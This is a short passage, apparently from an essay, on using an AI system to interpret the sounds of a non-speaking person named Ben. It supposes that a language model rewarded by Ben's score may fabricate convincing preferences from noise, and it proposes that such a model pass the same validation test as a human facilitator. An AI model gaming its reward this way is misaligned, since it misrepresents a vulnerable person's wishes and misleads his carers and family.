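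An AI system could help by keeping these records and noticing patterns that a tired carer misses. It could also be the least reliable helper, because a language model that turns Ben's sounds into fluent sentences may produce convincing preferences from noise, and it has an incentive to do so if its reward rises with Ben's score. The model should have to pass the same test as a human facilitator, on information that Ben has and the model doesn't. Until it passes, its sentences should be treated as the model's words, not Ben's, and the power to act on them should stay with someone whom Ben's family or an independent reviewer can replace.
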